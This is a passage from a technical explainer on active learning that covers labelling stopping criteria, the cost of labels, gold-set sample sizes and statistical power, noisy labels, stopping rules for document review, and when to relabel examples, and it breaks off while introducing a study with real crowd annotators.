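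Each run began with about ten labelled examples and added ten per round, chosen for uncertainty and variety. The researchers held out half of every dataset for testing and repeated each experiment on 30 random splits. They kept labelling until only 500 examples remained in the pool and recorded where each criterion would have stopped. The table gives the results for support vector machines, including the correlation between the metric and the model's accuracy.

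| Criterion | Metric | Condition | Correlation | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilizing predictions | Kappa between recent models on a stop set | At least 0.99 | 0.85 | Near saturation |
| Classification change | Share of pool with unchanged labels | 100% | 0.73 | Near saturation |
| Minimum expected error | Expected error over the pool | At most 0.01 | 0.69 | Late |
| Overall uncertainty | Uncertainty over the pool | At most 0.01 | 0.69 | Late |
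| Performance convergence | F-measure estimated from probabilities | At a new high, with hardly any slope | 0.69 | Late |
| Max confidence | Uncertainty on selected examples | At most 0.001 | 0.55 | Inconsistent |
| OracleAcc-MCS | Accuracy on the new batch | At least 0.9 | 0.53 | Inconsistent |
| Uncertainty convergence | Entropy of selected examples | At a new low, with hardly any slope | 0.50 | Inconsistent |
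| Entropy-MCS | Highest entropy in the pool | At most 0.01 | 0.47 | Inconsistent |
| Variance model | Variance of uncertainty over the pool | Falls twice in a row | 0.27 | Early |
| Extended variance model | Same | Falls twice by at least 0.001 | 0.27 | Early |
| SSNCut | Disagreement with a clustering of the pool | No new low for ten rounds | 0.17 | Early |
| Contradictory information | Confidence in wrong predictions on the new batch | Falls three times in a row | 0.08 | Early |

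The stabilizing predictions criterion tracked accuracy best and stopped near saturation, the point where accuracy stops rising. The classification change criterion usually stopped somewhat later. The early criteria stopped while accuracy was still climbing fast. Three others stopped well after accuracy had levelled off, which wastes labels unless errors have very serious consequences.

Only six of the 13 criteria triggered a stop in every test. Entropy-MCS did so on only one dataset, which is unsurprising because a single hard example can block it. When a criterion's inventors had suggested several thresholds, the researchers used the most lenient one, because preliminary runs with stricter ones often never stopped. They also concluded that the stopping conditions were less reliable than the metrics. For example, the max confidence metric correlated somewhat with accuracy but varied too much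 from round to round for a fixed threshold to work well.

The results also depended on the model. OracleAcc-MCS was erratic with support vector machines but did well with random forests and neural networks. With neural networks, the stabilizing predictions criterion failed to stop on avila, a dataset with 12 classes, so even the criterion with the best record needs a spending limit as a backup.

Labels clearly helped on all nine datasets, with accuracy rising by at least 24 points between the first ten labels and half the dataset. The researchers also left out datasets that their models fitted poorly. The comparison therefore shows how the criteria behave when a capable model has nothing more to learn, but not how they behave when a model cannot represent the task.

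It also included no pretrained language models, which most recent projects in language processing use. Training such a model twice on the same labels can produce different predictions, because training involves random choices. A team can measure this by training twice with different random seeds and calculating kappa between the two models on the stop set. If kappa is below 0.99, the team may not reach the standard cutoff however many labels it collects.

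### What another label is worth

None of these signals includes the price of a label or the harm done by an error. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues add both in a formula for the total cost of a project:

C = (1 − a)mn + jl

Here a is the model's accuracy when labelling stops, m is the cost of one wrong prediction, n is the number of predictions the model will make in its lifetime, j is the number of labels and l is the price of each label. The first term is the cost of the model's mistakes and the second is the cost of labelling. Ten more labels add 10l to the second term, so they save more than they cost if accuracy rises by more than 10l / (mn).

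The researchers worked through two cases. In one, an advertiser sends flyers to likely customers and considers 100 people a week for 20 weeks. Each wrong prediction loses a $20 sale, and each label requires surveying a customer, which costs $1. In the other, a model classifies 336,000 mammograms in a year. A radiologist takes four minutes to label one, which costs $13.60 in salary. The researchers estimate the cost of a missed cancer as $21,484, the difference in insurance payouts between early and later diagnosis. They treat false alarms as free, because a radiologist corrects them, and assume they are as common as missed cancers, so an error costs $10,742 on average.

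| | Marketing | Mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error (m) | $20 | $10,742 |
| Lifetime predictions (n) | 2,000 | 336,000 |
| Price of a label (l) | $1 | $13.60 |
| Accuracy gain at which ten labels break even | 0.00025 | 0.00000004 |
| Errors that ten labels must prevent | 0.5 | 0.013 |
| Labels worth buying for a 0.1-point gain | 40 | About 265,000 |

For the mammogram model, ten labels are worth their price if they raise accuracy by at least about 4 in 100 million. The best stopping criteria for this model were minimum expected error, overall uncertainty and classification change, and the stabilizing predictions criterion did nearly as well. Two of the top three had looked wasteful in the general comparison. For the advertiser, classification change and stabilizing predictions did best.

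If both models followed the example learning curve, with an error of 0.10 + 0.8/√n where n is now the number of labels, the next label would stop paying for itself after about 635 labels in the marketing case and about 224,000 in the mammogram case. One radiologist would need about seven years to label that many mammograms. The two models' real curves would differ, but the calculation shows that a flattened score can justify stopping one project but not another.

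Where errors are costly, the price of labels is rarely a reason to stop. The practical limits are expert time and whether more labels still improve the model at all. A gold set of 1,000 examples is too small to detect the improvements that matter here. One more correct answer changes measured accuracy by 0.001, which is more than 25,000 times the gain that would justify ten more mammogram labels. A team therefore has to forecast the gain from a learning curve, or keep labelling as long as its experts have nothing more useful to do.

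The formula also weighs all errors equally unless the team splits m by type of error. This matters for a rare disease, where overall accuracy barely reflects missed cases. The formula assumes that false alarms are free, but a second look by a radiologist costs $13.60 at the researchers' own rate. That is still small compared with the cost of a missed cancer.

Dimitrakakis and Savu-Krohn (2008), in *Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling*, included the price of a label in the stopping rule. Their algorithm starts with several families of learning curve, some falling quickly and some slowly. At each step it requests the label of a randomly chosen example, checks whether the current model gets it right and gives more weight to the curves that fit the results. It then predicts how much the next labels will reduce the error and stops if that reduction is worth less than the labels cost.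 In one illustration, each label cost the equivalent of 0.1 points of error.

This rule uses the previous section's forecasting method to decide when to stop, and a slow curve can make it wrong just as easily. It also needs labels for some randomly chosen examples, which usually improve the model less than selected ones. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues left it out of their comparison partly for that reason. However, the team still trains the model on the random labels.

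### What teams do in practice

Few teams use any of these methods. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* collected details of 33 projects from 2020 onwards in which people did the labelling:

| How labelling ended | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| The budget ran out | 39% |
| Score on a gold set | 30% |
| Fixed number of rounds or examples | 12% |
| Algorithmic stopping criterion | 12% |
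| Human assessment | 3% |

Twelve percent of 33 is only four projects, so the exact share means little. The responses, collected in December 2024 and January 2025, came mostly from academics, and the organisers had written directly to researchers who had published on active learning, so the survey probably overstates how common algorithmic criteria are in ordinary projects.

McEwen and colleagues reviewed 164 studies of machine learning on animal sounds and camera-trap images, and found that authors in wildlife monitoring also rarely report a stopping criterion. Most studies run until a fixed budget runs out or report results after a set number of cycles.

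A fixed budget is easy to plan and guarantees that labelling will end, which several of the 13 criteria do not. But as Ishibashi and Hino pointed out in 2020, a team may keep labelling after the model has learned enough, or stop while it could still improve a lot. A fixed budget also doesn't prevent the last labels from going to outliers. A sensible compromise is to treat the budget as a ceiling and use a criterion such as stabilizing predictions to decide whether to stop earlier.

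The 30% of projects that relied on a gold set had a more direct measure, but the set used labels that could have gone to training. McEwen and colleagues recommend explicitly dividing expert labels between training and validation. Labels that the model selected for training cannot double as validation data without correction, because they over-represent cases that are hard for the model. If a project with 2,000 labels uses all of them for active learning, it has no unbiased way to measure how good its model is.

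### Stable predictions can be wrong

Most of these criteria detect that a model has stopped changing, but its predictions can be stable and still wrong. Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker acknowledge that agreement on an unlabelled stop set doesn't show whether the predictions are correct. On their newsgroup tasks, the stabilizing predictions method stopped labelling at an average F-measure of 61. Stopping was reasonable, since training on all the data gave only 55, but anyone who needed a score of 90 would have had to change the model or its inputs.

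Wrong labels can produce the same stability. If the ad raters share the mistake about diet pills, the model learns to approve diet-pill ads with high confidence. Successive models agree about these ads, so kappa approaches 1. Expected error is low because it is calculated from the model's own probabilities. Accuracy on each new batch is high because the same raters supply the answers. The limit on the change in F-measure doesn't prevent this either, because it only limits the difference between two models' true scores, and both scores may be poor.

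Uncertainty sampling can also leave a model's mistake uncorrected even when the annotators are right. If an early model scores a new kind of unsafe ad at 0.03, the selection rule doesn't send it to an annotator, because the model is already confident. Without a label to correct them, the model's predictions for these ads stay the same from round to round, so the stop set may contain dozens of them without lowering kappa.

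As a safeguard, a team can have annotators label a random sample of the stop set once the criterion has been met, then count the model's errors in that sample. The team runs this check once instead of in every cycle. It would reveal the overlooked ads if they were common enough to appear in the sample, but it would not reveal the mistake about diet pills unless the people labelling the sample knew the rule that the raters had misapplied.

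## How can a real plateau be told from a noisy measurement?

Before a team trusts a flat score, it can check whether its gold set is large enough. The team chooses the smallest gain that would justify another cycle, then calculates how many gold examples it needs to detect a gain of that size.

### How many gold examples a small gain needs

Suppose the old model is right on 85% of all ads and the new one on 86%. Two conventions set how sure the team wants to be. Testing at the 5% level means that if the models were equally good, the test would report a difference only 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that the test would detect the real gain four times out of five. If the team tests each model on its own random sample, the number of examples per model is

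n = 7.85 × (a₁(1 − a₁) + a₂(1 − a₂)) / g²

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two accuracies, g is the gain, and 7.85 combines the two conventions. With accuracies of 0.85 and 0.86, n is about 19,500.

It is much cheaper to test both models on the same examples. An example that both get right, or both get wrong, carries no information about which is better. Only the discordant examples count, where exactly one model is right. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), a study of when to replace a model in use, applies a formula that Connor published in 1987 for this design. For small gains it is very close to

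n = 7.85 × d / g²

where d is the share of discordant examples. If the ad models differ in correctness on 6% of examples, the team needs about 4,700. Roughly 282 of those would be discordant, with the new model right on 165 and the old one on 117.

| Design | Examples needed to detect a one-point gain | Smallest gain that 500 examples detect with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Same examples, 3% discordant | 2,400 | 2.2 points |
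| Same examples, 6% discordant | 4,700 | 3.1 points |
| Same examples, 12% discordant | 9,400 | 4.3 points |
| Separate samples | 19,500 per model | 5.8 points |

With 500 shared examples and 6% discordance, the test would detect a real one-point gain only about 15% of the time. About one time in five, the better model would score no higher than the old one. If the two scores were identical, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 2.1. A gold set of 500 therefore cannot rule out a one-point gain. The set would need about 2,300 examples for an interval centred on zero to exclude that gain.

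*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that the same number of examples can be enough for one pair of models and too few for another. It also warns against treating the detectable gain as a cutoff, since a test can still find a smaller gain but will miss it more often than not. A team should record the discordant share in every cycle. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* did not record it in its experiments, so it is unclear how small a difference its deployed comparisons could have detected.

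Recall is measured only on unsafe ads. Detecting a one-point rise takes 4,700 of them if the two model versions disagree on 6%, and if 5% of all ads are unsafe, a random gold set would need 94,000 ads to include that many. Few teams can label a set that large, so most have to settle for detecting larger changes.

Small test sets reveal only large improvements, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) argued for language processing. The problem persists on public leaderboards. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared five open language models on four tasks, which gave 40 pairs. In 11 of them, the test had too few questions to detect a gap of the size observed. The 11 were all seven pairs with gaps of two points or less and four of the ten with gaps between two and five points; no larger gap was affected.

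The formulas also assume the examples are independent. On MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, two neighbouring models were 6.6 points apart. Kotawala calculated that 432 independent questions would be enough to detect that gap. But the gap came mostly from particular subjects, and allowing for this raised the requirement to 13,621 questions. A gold set with forty near-copies of one ad has the same weakness, because a model that learns the ad gains forty correct answers at once.

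Off-the-shelf calculators can also lead to the wrong sample size. Many handle only separate samples, so users may try to correct the result by hand for the correlation between the models. In Kotawala's example, this correction gave a sample size of 515 with three of five common tools, when 1,028 examples were needed.

### Choosing and checking on the same gold set

The calculation so far covers a single comparison, but a team usually scores every new model on the same gold set and keeps the best. Suppose ten successive models all have a true accuracy of 85%, and any two of them differ in correctness on 6% of 500 gold examples. The highest of the ten scores will be about 86.2% on average, because the team has picked the model that happened to make the fewest errors on the gold set.

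This inflated score can create a false plateau. If the next model really is one point better, its expected score is 86%, slightly below the record, and a team that waits for a new best score would count the cycle as a failure. A team can avoid this by choosing between models on one gold set and measuring the chosen model on another, unused set. Experts should also avoid rewriting the guidelines around particular gold examples, since the training labels would then improve more for cases like those than for others.

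Testing after every cycle also raises the chance of a wrong conclusion. If nothing has changed, each test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of showing a difference, and ten independent tests have a 40% chance of showing at least one. Missing a real improvement is even more likely with a small test set. Suppose every cycle really adds one point, and the rule is to stop at the first cycle without a measured rise. With 500 test examples, the chance of stopping is about 20% at each cycle and nearly 90% over ten cycles, if the cycles are independent.

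The simplest correction divides the 5% equally among the planned checks. With ten checks, each uses the 0.5% level, and a one-point gain requires about 8,000 examples instead of 4,700. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which tested language models for biases in stages, instead used alpha spending, which also fixes the total error rate but divides it unevenly. The version in that study gives very little of it to the early checks, so only a large difference can end the test early. A team that doesn't know how many checks it will make needs a threshold that stays valid however long it continues. Kotawala found that such a threshold roughly doubled the number of examples needed on MMLU-Pro.

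A team with a small gold set can also compare models that are several cycles apart. If each cycle adds one point, models four cycles apart differ by four points. Even if one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of examples, about 490 examples are enough to detect that gain. But the team may learn of a plateau up to four cycles late.

### When the gold labels are wrong

Gold labels contain mistakes too. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in 2021 that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in ten widely used test sets. On a yes-or-no task, if a share e of the gold labels is wrong at random, then

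measured gain = (1 − 2e) × true gain

If 5% of the gold labels are wrong (e = 0.05), an 85% accurate model scores 81.5% and an 86% accurate one scores 82.4%. The measured gain shrinks from 1 point to 0.9, so the team needs about 5,800 shared examples to detect it instead of 4,700. A perfect model would score 95%, so a score that levels off near that value may have reached the limit of the gold set.

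Shared error does more damage because it can reverse the result. If 20 of the 1,000 ads in the gold set are for diet pills and the specialists wrongly marked them all safe, a model that learns to block them loses two points. If it also gains one point on the other ads, the team sees a one-point fall even though the model has improved.

Experts can look for such mistakes by reviewing the discordant examples, which would number only 30 in a set of 500. They should review all 30 without knowing which model gave which answer. If they checked only the examples that the new model apparently got wrong, they would correct the mistakes that hurt it and leave the ones that helped it.

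### Why selected examples give a biased score

Scoring a model on the expert labels from each active learning cycle makes it look worse than it is and can also hide its progress. Each new batch consists of the examples the current model is least sure about, so the model may get about 60% of every batch right even as the hard region shrinks from 20% of the pool to 5%. If it is right on 98% of the rest, its accuracy on the whole pool rises from about 90% to 96%, while its score on the batches stays flat.

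Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime*, showed the bias on artificial data. They created two overlapping classes and drew 30 labelled examples at a set distance from the best boundary between them. They estimated accuracy by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the labels and tests on the rest. When the examples lay close to the boundary, the estimate was far below the true accuracy. When the examples lay far from it, the estimate was too high because they were all easy to classify.

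In principle, a team can correct for selection by weighting. An ad that had a 50% chance of being chosen counts twice, and one that had a 1% chance counts a hundred times. But standard uncertainty sampling gives most ads no chance of being chosen, and weighting the chosen ads can't make up for the missing ones. Even when every ad has some chance, a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the result. Kottke and colleagues tried several ways of estimating accuracy during active learning and found none reliable, even on their simple data. They considered extra labels for evaluation counterproductive because active learning is meant to save labels, but their result supports the advice of McEwen and colleagues to set some aside for validation.

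### More items or more raters per item?

A team with a fixed budget for gold labels can have many items labelled once or fewer items labelled several times. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes Google Research's work on this choice. The full study, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), used a simulator fitted to datasets in which several people had rated each item. The simulator generated answers for a group of human raters and two models. Model A answered like the raters, and model B did the same with a set amount of added error, so A was better by design. The researchers varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number per item from 1 to 500 to find the smallest budget at which a test could reliably tell the models apart.

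The measures compared include accuracy and total variation. Accuracy checks each model's answer against the raters' most common answer. Total variation compares the whole spread of answers, so it distinguishes an item that raters split 60–40 from one they split 90–10. The table shows the smallest budgets for one level of added error.

| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings (per item) | Total variation: total ratings (per item) |
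|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensiveness across cultures | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Tweets about jobs, point of view | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Tweets about jobs, job changes | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

When the metric was accuracy, rating as many items as possible once or twice usually worked best. In one simulation with 2,500 ratings, the better model came out ahead 86% of the time when each rating went to a different item, but only 41% of the time when 25 items were rated 100 times each. Measuring total variation took dozens of raters per item, because one or two ratings are too few to estimate the spread of opinion.

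Korn and Welty conclude that the usual one to five raters are often too few and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough with the right balance. Both conclusions need care when we judge whether a model has reached a plateau. The first applies mainly to measures of the spread of opinion, and the second depends on how far apart the simulated models were. On the first three datasets in the table, the accuracy gap at the smallest budget was between 3 and 6 points, much more than a late cycle is likely to add.

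The arithmetic for wrong gold labels helps explain the result for accuracy. Suppose a single rater is wrong at random on 10% of items. Detecting the one-point gain then takes about 7,400 items, each labelled once. If three raters vote, the error rate falls to 2.8% and about 5,300 items are enough, but that means 15,900 ratings. Comparing two models therefore takes fewer ratings with one label per item. Voting is still useful if the team needs to know the model's actual accuracy, because random label errors distort that figure more than they distort a comparison.

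Earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions about how many ratings to collect per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were consistently more stable with one rating on each document than with two ratings on half as many documents. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible. The first study had only three ratings per item, so it could not test large groups of raters.

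The simulator also treats each rating as independent, although in practice one person labels many items and may be strict on all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings while keeping this pattern. In the toxicity data, the same raters had labelled whole batches of 20 comments. Keeping the batches together raised the minimum budget for accuracy from 500 ratings to 2,500. The same 123 people rated all the chatbot conversations, and there the minimum was 5,000 ratings with 40 per item, so one rating per item is not always best. A team should record who gave each label and avoid relying on a handful of people for the whole gold set. Nobody on the project has yet tested the simulator's recommendations by collecting new ratings. *Forest vs Tree* gives cost as the reason.

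### Guarantees from document review

Lawyers searching a company's files for evidence and researchers searching for every study of a treatment need to find nearly all the relevant documents. They can use technology-assisted review, which works much like an annotation cycle. A model ranks the documents, people read those near the top, and their decisions retrain the model. But its goal is to find the relevant documents in one fixed collection, so a random sample of the unread ones can give a statistical guarantee about how many remain.

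Suppose reviewers have found 400 relevant documents and 10,000 are still unread. They read a random 300 of those and find nothing relevant. If 1% of the unread documents were relevant, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding none in a sample of 300. The reviewers can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the unread documents, or 100, are relevant. Recall is then at least 400 / (400 + 100), or 80%.

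Even with no relevant documents in a sample of 300, the search could have missed one relevant document in five. To guarantee 95% recall, the reviewers would have to rule out 22 or more missing relevant documents, which takes a sample of about 1,270 with no relevant documents in it. If the sample of 300 had contained one relevant document, the guaranteed recall would have dropped to about 72%.

In *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020) built a stopping rule on this reasoning. Reviewers choose a recall target and a confidence level, and stop when the evidence shows, at that confidence level, that they have reached the target. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) notes that Callaghan and Müller-Hansen evaluated the rule on 20 reviews from medicine and computer science.

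Some widely used rules have no such guarantee. One common rule estimates recall after every batch and stops the first time the estimate reaches the target. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, proved that this rule falls short of the target on average. Stopping at the first high enough estimate favours estimates that are high by chance, just as picking the best of ten gold scores does. In their example, the target is 50% and reviewers stop after finding half of a random sample of relevant documents. With a sample of ten, average recall is only about 45%.

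A valid stopping rule sets in advance how many of the sampled relevant documents the review must find, with a margin for chance. To establish 80% recall with 95% confidence, a review with a sample of 14 relevant documents must continue until it has found all 14, while one with a sample of 100 can stop after finding 87. Average recall at the stopping point is about 93% with the small sample and 86% with the large one, so reviewers using the small sample read much further than the target requires. Lewis and colleagues found that a larger sample reduces the total work in almost all scenarios.

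More recently, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) questioned whether recall is the right target in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*. They studied reviews of medical tests, whose readers may only need to know whether a test catches more than 75% of cases. The better of their rules stops the review when the 95% confidence interval for the share of cases caught no longer includes 75%. Across 135 questions, it saved 74% of the reading and reached the same conclusion as the full evidence 92.6% of the time, although it found only 42% of the relevant studies. But an older rule, which stops when the rate of new finds drops sharply, saved 75% of the reading and agreed with the full evidence 98% of the time. The new rule did better on whether a test gave too many false alarms, saving 85% of the reading with 97% agreement, compared with 75% and 99% for the older rule.

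In a companion paper, *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026), the same researchers put a price on reading further. Reviewers continue only while

chance that the next document matters × value of knowing the truth > cost of reading it

If knowing for certain whether a patent application is valid is worth £2,000, and the next document has a 0.1% chance of being decisive, reading it is worth at most £2. If reading each document costs £5, the examiner should stop. The paper reports that stopping rules like this usually gave a better overall return than recall targets, under the costs and payoffs it assumed.

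These methods are not yet routine. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* looked at 96 evidence reviews in which software had excluded records without a human reading them, and 57 of the reviews did not state their stopping rule.

An annotation team can use the sampling method to check the ads that its model has passed as safe. If experts find no unsafe ads in a random sample of 300, then with 95% confidence no more than about 1% of the passed ads are unsafe. This limit applies only to the collection that the team sampled, so it may not hold once new kinds of ad arrive. It also assumes that the experts recognise every unsafe ad they see. If they miss one in five at random, the limit rises to about 1.25%. The sample puts no limit on unsafe ads that all the experts mistake for safe ones.

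## Should the next label go to a new example or an old one?

A team has to choose between more items and more raters per item for its training data too. In each cycle, the ad company can pay a rater to label a new ad, which adds an example, or to relabel an old one, which may correct a mistake. If raters never made mistakes, the second label would be wasted. When they err at random, the better choice depends on how often they err, what kind of model the team is training and how many labels it can afford.

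### How much a vote improves a label

Suppose each rater is right on 75% of ads and there are two classes. Suppose also that errors are independent, so one rater's mistake on an ad doesn't make another rater's mistake on it more likely. A majority of three raters is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.42 + 0.42 = 0.84

*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) gives the general formula for the chance that a majority vote is correct. The formula adds up the chances of every result in which wrong votes are in the minority.

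| Accuracy of one rater | Three votes | Five votes | Seven votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 61% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 71% |
| 75% | 84% | 90% | 93% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 99.7% |

Each extra pair of votes adds less to label accuracy than the one before. For raters who are right 75% of the time, the first extra pair adds about nine percentage points, the second five and the third three. If raters are right less than half the time, voting makes the labels worse.

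The formula fails if some ads mislead every rater. Suppose raters are still right 75% of the time overall, but all of them get the same tenth of the ads wrong. Each rater is then right on 83% of the other ads. Three votes give the right label on 83% of all ads, and the team would probably not notice the difference from the expected 84%. Five votes give 87% instead of 90%, and no number of votes can raise accuracy above 90%.

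Voting is also less useful when raters differ in skill. If three raters are right on 65%, 75% and 85% of ads, their majority is right on 84.9%. The best rater alone would do just as well with a third as many labels, but the team has to know who that is.

### When relabelling wins

Every repeated label means one fewer new example, so improving the labels does not always improve the model. Sheng and colleagues tested this trade-off on 12 datasets by flipping a set share of the correct labels at random. They trained decision trees, which classify an example through a series of simple tests. On a dataset about mushrooms, when labels were right 60% of the time, relabelling the same 100 examples improved the model more than labelling new ones. With 50 examples and labels that were right 80% of the time, labelling new examples helped more, because even perfect labels on the original 50 would have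 left the model with much room to improve.

That comparison treated unlabelled examples as free. If preparing an example costs as much as three labels, an example costs the price of eight labels when it gets five and four when it gets one, so the same budget covers half as many examples with five labels each. With 60% accurate labels, taking a vote among five labels beat using single labels on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. This matters less for the company's ads, which cost almost nothing to add, than for something like a tissue sample that a laboratory has to prepare.

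Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, challenged the habit of collecting several labels per example when examples are free. In one of their schemes, two annotators label each example, and a third labels it only if the first two disagree. With 75% accurate annotators, this takes an average of 2.375 labels per example. A budget of 500 labels then covers about 210 examples at 84% accuracy, compared with 500 examples at 75% accuracy if each is labeled once.

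The type of model affects which of those datasets is better. Lin and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to identify senior citizens by age. If the model can only choose one cut-off age, a few wrong labels barely move the cut-off, and more examples help place it precisely. If the model can divide the ages into any number of ranges, it may create a false exception around every wrong label. In simulations with 500 labels and 75% accurate annotators, logistic regression, which draws a single straight boundary, and support vector machines did best with one label per example. More flexible models, such as decision trees and random forests, did better with relabelling. Relabelling helped logistic regression more as the number of input features rose.

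Relabelling helps most when annotators are moderately accurate. Seven votes raise label accuracy by 18 percentage points if each annotator is right 75% of the time, but by only six if each is right 55% of the time. The gain is also smaller at 90% than at 75%, because fewer labels are wrong to begin with.

New examples become the better choice as the labelling budget grows. In simulations with decision trees, relabelling did better at first, but labelling each example once overtook it at about 60,000 labels when annotators were 75% accurate, and at about 4,000 when they were 55% accurate. With enough data, a model can average out labelling errors across similar examples. If it is trained on hundreds of party-dress ads with one label each, the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones, and the data also covers hundreds of different dresses.

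With simulated annotators who were 55% accurate, relabelling helped logistic regression on only five of 12 real datasets, all five of which had at least 100 features. Decision trees tended to do better with relabelling on all 12, but they were less accurate than logistic regression. A team that finds relabelling helpful should therefore also try a simpler model, which might make the extra labels unnecessary.

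Another way to avoid paying for repeated labels is to estimate which annotators to trust. Methods that compare annotators with one another need several labels per example. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, compare each annotator with the model instead. They train a model on the raw labels, use its predictions to estimate how often each annotator confuses one class with another, and retrain with the labels weighted by those estimates. An annotator who answers at random disagrees with the model more often than a careful one, and the difference becomes clear once both have labelled enough examples.

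Khetan and colleagues proved that when unlabelled examples are free and annotators are accurate enough, labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer several times. Their experiments on image datasets, including one with real crowd labels, supported this. But the method assumes that an annotator is equally likely to make a given mistake on every example of a class. Raters who all wrongly approve diet-pill ads would therefore look reliable, because the model's predictions would match their labels.

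### Which old examples deserve another label?

Giving every example the same number of labels wastes many of them on easy cases. But Sheng and colleagues found that relabeling the examples with the most evenly split votes eventually did worse than spreading labels evenly. With 60% accurate annotators, an example with 600 votes for one class and 400 for the other has a nearly even split, although its label is almost certain. Such examples keep getting more labels under this method, while an example with three wrong votes and no correct ones never gets another.

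They replaced the size of the split with an estimate of the chance that the majority is wrong. To calculate it, they first treated every long-run share of votes for a class as equally likely, then updated on the votes received. The estimate is 0.31 for a vote of two to one, 0.06 for three to zero and practically zero for 600 to 400. They then combined this score with the model's uncertainty, so that an example ranked high only if both the majority label and the model's prediction were uncertain.

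The test used labels that were 60% accurate and started with three per example. Averaged over the 12 datasets and the whole labelling process, accuracy was 73.7% when extra labels were spread evenly, 76.4% with the vote score, 78.8% with model uncertainty and 79.5% with both. All of these rules chose only among old examples, so the experiment couldn't show when to move on to new ones.

Lin, Mausam and Weld (2016), in *Re-Active Learning*, studied rules for choosing whether to label a new example or relabel an old one. Ordinary uncertainty sampling can get stuck when it is allowed to pick either. Suppose the model is least sure about an ad that several raters have already marked safe. If another rater also marks it safe, the majority label stays the same, so retraining produces the same model and the rule picks the same ad in the next cycle.

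Their alternative, impact sampling, picks the example whose next label could change the model's predictions the most. For each candidate, the team trains one model as if the next label were "safe" and another as if it were "unsafe", then counts how many predictions change. If an old ad already has two "safe" votes, one more vote cannot reverse the majority, so the team trains the model as if the majority had flipped and divides the number of changed predictions by three, the number of "unsafe" votes needed to flip it.

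Lin and colleagues report that impact sampling significantly outperformed traditional active learning on synthetic and real datasets. To save computing time, one version compares only the most uncertain new example with the most uncertain old one. This version can still require four extra training runs per label, which is impractical for a large network.

### One scale for new and old examples

A cheaper method needs no trial training runs. Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, estimate how likely each example's current label is to be right, and the team labels the examples with the lowest scores first. For an old example, the score is a weighted average:

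score = (w·m + v/K + sum of vⱼ·aⱼ) / (w + v + sum of vⱼ)

Here m is the model's probability for the current label, K is the number of classes, and aⱼ is the probability that annotator j's vote gives to that label. The weights w and vⱼ reflect the estimated reliability of the model and of annotator j, and v is the average annotator weight. Annotators get higher weights when they agree with one another more often, and the model gets a higher weight when it agrees more often with the consensus on examples that have several labels. A new example has no votes, so the sums are zero and the model's best guess serves as the current label.

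Suppose the model gives each of three ads a 90% chance of being safe. All the weights are 1, and a vote gives 0.8 to the class the annotator chose and 0.2 to the other.

| Ad | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One rater said "unsafe" | (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 3 | 0.53 |
| No label yet | (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 | 0.70 |
| One rater said "safe" | (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.73 |

The team would first relabel the ad where the rater's label differs from the model's prediction, then label the new ad, and leave the third ad until last.

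The term v/K is meant to favour examples with few labels, but it can fail when there are only two classes. If ten raters split evenly on an ad and the model gives it a 60% chance of being safe, the score with these weights is 0.51. A new ad with the same prediction scores 0.55, so the ad with no settled answer could keep getting labels ahead of the new one. With more classes, v/K is smaller and lowers the scores of examples with few labels. Goh and Mueller tested tasks with four and ten classes, so a team with a two-class task should cap the number of labels per example.

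Tests of ActiveLab covered robot sensor readings, with simulated annotators who were wrong 15% of the time, and photographs with real human labels. ActiveLab produced more accurate models than the other methods, which included random selection and uncertainty sampling. Part of the advantage may come from how it combines votes, because the other methods used a simple majority.

Goh and Mueller also used the robot data to compare ActiveLab with a rule that labelled only new examples, at several error rates. Allowing relabelling worked as well or better at every rate, and they say it appears vital when more than 20% of labels are wrong. They say this contradicts the 2014 findings of Lin and colleagues, but the results are easy to reconcile because ActiveLab relabels only doubtful examples, while the 2014 schemes applied the same rule to every example. The robot test also used a flexible, tree-based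 model and a pool of only 1,500 new examples, and the 2014 study had found relabelling most useful for flexible models and small budgets.

### A test with real annotators

Most of these experiments simulated annotators, but Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) hired people through the freelance site Upwork for *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*. Each annotator labelled all 3,000 texts in one of three datasets, for four cents a text, and could enter 0 when unsure.

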